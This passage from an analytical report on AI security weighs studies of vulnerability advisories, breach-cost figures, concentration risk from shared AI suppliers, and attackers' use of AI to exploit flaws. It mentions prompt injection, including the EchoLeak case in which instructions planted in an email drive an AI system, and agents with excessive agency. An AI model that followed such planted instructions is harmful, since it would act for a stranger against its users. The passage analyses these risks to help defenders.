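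The researchers found no new type of coding mistake. The most common were old ones, such as letting an outsider's text run as code or loading unsafe files. They then took 100 advisories at random, leaving out packages unrelated to language models, and labeled them with the risks in a widely used list from OWASP. An advisory could have several labels.

| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
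| Excessive agency (an AI system with too much power to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of a model's output | 12 |

The 44 advisories with the supply-chain label mostly involve ordinary flaws, such as a missing login, in components that other products use, rather than tampering by attackers. The risks most specific to AI are prompt injection, excessive agency and unsafe handling of output. Allowing for the overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report, 29 of the 100 advisories had at least one of these.

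The study got that result partly because it used advisories, which, like the CVE system, suit faulty code better than problems with models. It would therefore tend to find old kinds of mistakes even if attackers mostly used new methods.

The study of developers' discussions by Nguyen and colleagues avoids this problem because developers can post about anything that worries them. In the 753 posts that the researchers read closely, they recorded 1,525 mentions of security problems. Of these, 945 concerned ordinary software, 339 outside tools and packages, 164 models, and 77 data. The mentions of models and data, which are the ones specific to AI, made up about 16% of the total.

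The 16% AI share depends on some debatable choices. The largest group, with 325 mentions, is compatibility problems, such as a program that crashes because it can't read a file type. Many people wouldn't call these security problems, and excluding them raises the AI share to 20%. The researchers also counted 85 mentions of unsafe file loading as ordinary software problems. Many of these concern pickle files, and counting all 85 as AI problems raises the share further, from 20% to 27%.

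The two studies therefore found similar shares of AI-specific problems, between a sixth and a third of the total. Neither study weights flaws by the damage they did. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their projects in January 2025, when fewer companies had agents that could act on what they read. The posts mentioned only 39 solutions to problems with models and data, about one for every six problems, compared with one for every two problems with software and outside tools.

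### Whether AI has created new security problems

Some security specialists think new AI products are failing in familiar ways. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the attacks on AI in IBM's study as the same problems with identities, connections and cloud settings that companies have had for years. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or interfaces (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). On this view, companies should spend their money on logins, patches and narrower permissions, and a separate field of AI security would mostly distract them.

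IBM's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such measures help. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations that had an AI breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, while 40% of all 602 organisations used such controls. If exactly 20% of the 602, or about 120, had an AI breach, then about 31% of the organisations without controls would have had one, compared with 4% of those with them.

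The true difference is probably smaller. A company that has just lost data through its AI is likely to decide that its controls weren't proper. Companies with good access controls also tend to do other things well. Still, even a much smaller effect would be large for a measure that has nothing to do with how a model works.

The opposing view is that AI changes what attackers can get, even when they get in by an old method. Gateways and agents hold many credentials, prompts carry secrets through several companies, and an agent may follow instructions in text written by a stranger.

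One way to compare these views is to ask what would have happened in each case if the product had contained no AI.

| Case | The way in | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | A reason to connect a chat tool to customer records |
| LiteLLM in October | A leaked key that nobody had revoked | Keys to paid models, which were worth stealing |
| Inference providers | Break-ins at the providers | Secrets in readable prompts |
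| EchoLeak | Instructions in an email | The whole method of attack |

In the first three cases, ordinary precautions could have kept the attackers out. But without AI, there would have been less to steal, so the first view explains how the break-ins happened better than how much harm they did. EchoLeak is the only case that could not have happened without a language model, and Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

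IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. No single cause accounted for more than 27% of the AI breaches, so this average is probably based on a few dozen organisations at most. IBM names none of them, which makes the losses hard to check.

Better evidence would come from comparing AI products with ordinary online services of the same age and size that connect to as many customer systems. If breaches were equally frequent and damaging in both, the risks would be familiar ones. If AI products had as many breaches but lost more in each, that would support the concern about credentials and prompts. Investigators would also need to record whether a model had processed the attacker's text before the damage occurred. GitHub's advisories have no field for this, as Shifat and colleagues point out, so researchers have to read each one to find out.

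Testers could also run an experiment in which they fix every ordinary flaw in a group of AI products, then pay skilled attackers to try again. The attacks that still worked would be a fair measure of the risk AI itself adds.

### Why shared suppliers matter

Average losses can also hide an important difference between many separate failures and one large one. Suppose 100 firms each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, two of them have one. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten or more firms have a breach in the same year is

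Σ (from k = 10 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k) ≈ 0.000034

This is about 1 in 29,000. C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of 100.

Now suppose that all the risk comes from one supplier that every firm uses. The average is still two breaches a year, but each year there is a 2% chance that all 100 firms have one together, and otherwise none does. If each breach costs $1 million, an insurer that covers all the firms and holds $9 million can pay for nine breaches. It would run out of money about once in 50 years with the shared supplier, compared with about once in 29,000 years if the risks were independent.

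Even if the supplier accounted for only a twentieth of each firm's 2% risk, all 100 firms would still fail together about once in 1,000 years. That is 29 times as often as ten or more firms would fail in the same year if all the risks were independent.

Sharing a supplier can still be the better choice. A large supplier can pay for a security team that 100 small firms could not each afford. If that team cut the annual risk from 2% to 0.5%, average losses would fall by three quarters, although all the firms would still fail together once every 200 years on average. A central supplier can also stop an attack for all its customers, as Salesloft and Salesforce did when they revoked the Drift tokens.

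Financial regulators worry about dependence on a few AI suppliers because banks depend on one another. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has warned that generative AI relies on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and trained models. It proposed that authorities track how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch suppliers. The FSB concedes that this is hard to monitor, partly because data are limited and suppliers are not transparent.

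Banks can't easily avoid the problem by building their own models, because of the cost and the shortage of specialists. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's view that firms often have to choose between using the leading suppliers' models and using no generative AI. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that research published by the European Central Bank in November 2026 found that institutions can share risks through the same technology even when they use it for different tasks.

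In August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the cyber risk from the most capable AI models. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that he called for preparing for severe scenarios in which many firms, or the technology they share, fail at the same time, and that he wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch. The FSB has since proposed that firms manage supply-chain and concentration risks when they use outside AI, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

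These are warnings about what could happen, and there is still little evidence on how concentrated the risk is. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems at British financial firms. But this figure doesn't show how many suppliers provide that AI. Regulators would also need to know which suppliers rely on the same gateway, host or model.

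### AI that finds flaws and AI that exploits them

AI can also change the amount of harm by finding flaws in software, including software that contains no AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Rewriting the Software Supply Chain, but is it Secure?* (2026) reports that models specialised in security have greatly increased the number of flaws people find, particularly in open-source software. Developers and attackers can both use such models.

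For a product that isn't yet on sale, this mostly helps the developer. In the earlier example of testing time, a vendor that bore a quarter of the harm released its product with 24 flaws. If AI made testing twice as fast, the cheapest choice for the vendor would be to release with 12, and the harm to others would fall from $9 million to $4.5 million. If attackers also used AI and did twice as much damage with each remaining flaw, the vendor would test longer and release with six, and the harm to others would still be $4.5 million.

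Products already in use are at greater risk, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the owner installs the fix. According to Verizon, companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. In the earlier LiteLLM example, if owners took 43 days instead of 14 to patch half of the remaining installations, 92% would still be unpatched after 5.3 days, instead of 77%.

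Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that British financial regulators say AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. This puts the most pressure on companies that run their own gateways and models and have to install each fix themselves.

So far, attackers seem to use AI mainly to do familiar things faster. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people or groups that had used Anthropic's Claude models for malicious hacking, against its rules. The median attacker asked for help with 15 known techniques, and the typical technique appeared in 55 existing pieces of malware. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques rare in known malware. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the attackers as a high or critical risk. The study covers only attackers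 whom Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may have avoided detection or run their own model. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its 2025 data predate the latest models.

*AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a more recent campaign, in which an attacker used six AI tools to automate and speed up a familiar kind of attack, a worldwide search for vulnerable web servers. The attacker stole more than 50,000 keys and other secrets, including keys to AI services, from over 400 organisations. The account comes from the security firm CloudSEK, which recovered a log covering only ten days. The attacker got in through a flaw in ordinary web software that had been public since December 2025, so patching would have stopped the initial break-in regardless of the AI tools used.

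IBM found that breaches in which attackers used AI cost about $1 million more than average, and that organisations using AI and automation in their own security saved $1.93 million per breach. Neither difference shows how much AI itself changed the cost, because attackers may save their best tools for rich targets, and companies that can afford AI for defence probably have more skilled staff. About half of the breached organisations used AI agents to detect and contain attacks, but only 18% used them to find and manage the vulnerabilities that can let attackers in.
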